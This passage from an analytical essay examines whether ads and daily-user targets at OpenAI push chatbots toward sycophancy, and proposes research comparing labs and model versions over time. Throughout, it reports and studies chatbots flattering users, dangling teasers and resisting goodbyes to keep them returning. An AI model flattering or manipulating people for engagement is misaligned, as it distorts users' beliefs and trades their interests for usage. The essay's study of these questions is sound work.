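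This keeps an advertiser from paying for a better mention in today's answer, but it doesn't settle what goes into the next model. OpenAI doesn't state in its ad principles or help page whether ad clicks or conversations with Sponsored Agents can become training data for the chat model. The conversations would matter more because they could contain a lot of sales talk, though sales talk would make up a far smaller share of the training data than in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. OpenAI could settle the question for ads with a one-line statement excluding both from training.

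Even if the data were kept completely separate, managers could still choose chat models by how many people return. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A company can keep that promise while aiming for more daily users, since someone who visits for only two minutes a day still counts as one. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, wrote that the company reportedly already optimizes for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. Hitzig was relying on press reports, so her claim adds an informed opinion but no new evidence.

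Outsiders would find it hard to check how training has changed the answers. Anyone can read the weights in X's published ranking code, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that a language model's inner workings are far more intricate than a feed's. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in January that he had asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, how they would protect users from manipulation if they put ads in their chatbots.

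### Policies against chasing attention

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable, since people return daily to a good dictionary or weather forecast, and a chatbot that nobody opened twice would probably be a bad one. But flattery can also bring people back, and no one can tell from the return rate alone whether people returned for usefulness or flattery.

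OpenAI has sometimes put other goals ahead of usage. It released GPT-5 as a less validating default model, although some users complained that it felt cold and that they had lost a friend. ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions, a feature that a company concerned only with time spent would probably not add. OpenAI's head of monetization has ranked user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. In October 2026, the company reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and human agency.

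Some of these decisions have been easy to revise. In 2020, OpenAI staff argued over whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's language model, after seeing how attached people became to their companions. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025, it was planning erotic conversations for adults and had given customers a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one. Customers who pick the friendly personality have asked for the warmth, but the same competitive pressure was behind that autumn's usage goal. A policy that OpenAI can reverse in a few months gives limited assurance about its later models.

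Anthropic has gone further in public. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic also has no plans for ads in Claude and intends to rely on subscriptions and business customers. That removes one motive for maximizing the number of users, but Anthropic still needs people to renew their subscriptions. The published principle also doesn't show how Claude behaves in practice, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users give a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

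### Would any company have done the same?

A simpler explanation is that any company selling subscriptions or ads to hundreds of millions of people would set usage targets, whoever it hired. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the ads by saying that the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to more people. When Anthropic mocked chatbot ads in its Super Bowl commercials, Altman replied that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than there are Claude users in the whole United States. *OpenAI COO says ads will be 'an iterative process'* quotes Altman as concluding that the two companies have differently shaped problems. Neither executive mentions anyone's previous employer, and the cost of serving free users is enough to explain the need for revenue.

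The timeline also fits this explanation, since Turley began tracking usage within months of ChatGPT's success. Google didn't need to recruit anyone from outside to want ads in Gemini. Its parent company, Alphabet, also announces the app's monthly user numbers, which passed 1 billion in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

OpenAI sells subscriptions, charges some customers by use and runs advertising, and each business would push a model in a different direction. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and every message uses computing power the company must pay for, so a subscription business gains from renewals and not from long chats. A customer who pays by use brings in more money with every extra answer. Advertising rewards a large audience that returns often and talks about things it might buy.

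The disagreement over Weil's memo is the best reason not to dismiss the influence of staff. Murati and Weil worked for the same company, with the same investors and costs, but wanted different strategies, so the billion-user goal wasn't automatic. Investors may still favor leaders who accept such goals, in which case the company would have set a similar goal somewhat later under someone else.

Business pressure probably explains why OpenAI adopted usage targets, while its hires may have affected which targets it chose and how strongly it pursued them. Only the effect of the hires would count as inheritance from a feed. That effect is hard to define because A/B tests and daily-user counts are now standard across the software industry. A product manager from Dropbox knows them as well as one from Facebook, and it is hard to say what either would have measured if engagement businesses had never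 existed.

### What a comparison across labs could show

Ranking today's chatbots by flattery would not separate the influence of staff from that of business goals, because Google and Meta have both the ad business and the staff who built it. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their plans for advertising, but also in their customers, training methods and histories. To test the influence of staff, researchers would also need to count the people at each lab who used to work on feeds and ads, using the same method for every lab, and to count those who make training decisions separately.

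Changes over time would be more informative. Researchers could run the same ordinary conversations through dated versions of each lab's models, count unearned praise, unrequested teasers and resistance to goodbyes, and check whether the counts changed after a new product chief arrived or the company adopted a usage target or introduced ads. If staff matter most, the behavior should shift after key hires even when the business stays the same, whereas if money matters most, it should shift after the company changes how it earns money, even with the same people in charge.

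A lab without ads would serve as a control for industry-wide trends. If, hypothetically, teasers rose from 10% to 16% of one company's conversations after it introduced ads, while an ad-free competitor's rose from 10% to 13% over the same months, only 3 of the 6 percentage points would need an explanation specific to the first company. Timing also matters because a model can take many months to develop. For example, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, shortly before Simo joined OpenAI, so its lower sycophancy is not evidence of Simo's influence.

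Comparing countries with and without ads during OpenAI's gradual rollout would mainly show how ads affect users. It could reveal an effect on the model only if OpenAI trained different models for the two groups of countries. Gemini would offer a better test if Google puts ads in the app while the same team continues to train the model, because researchers could compare versions from before and after the change. A rise in teasers or flattery without a change of leadership would favor the business explanation, especially if Claude showed no similar rise.

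Records of release decisions would be a more direct test. For each update, a company could disclose the A/B results, any objections from testers, and who made the final choice. If managers who came from feed and ad businesses approved versions that flatter users more often than colleagues working under the same targets, their backgrounds would be a plausible cause. If both groups approved them about equally often, the targets would be the better explanation.
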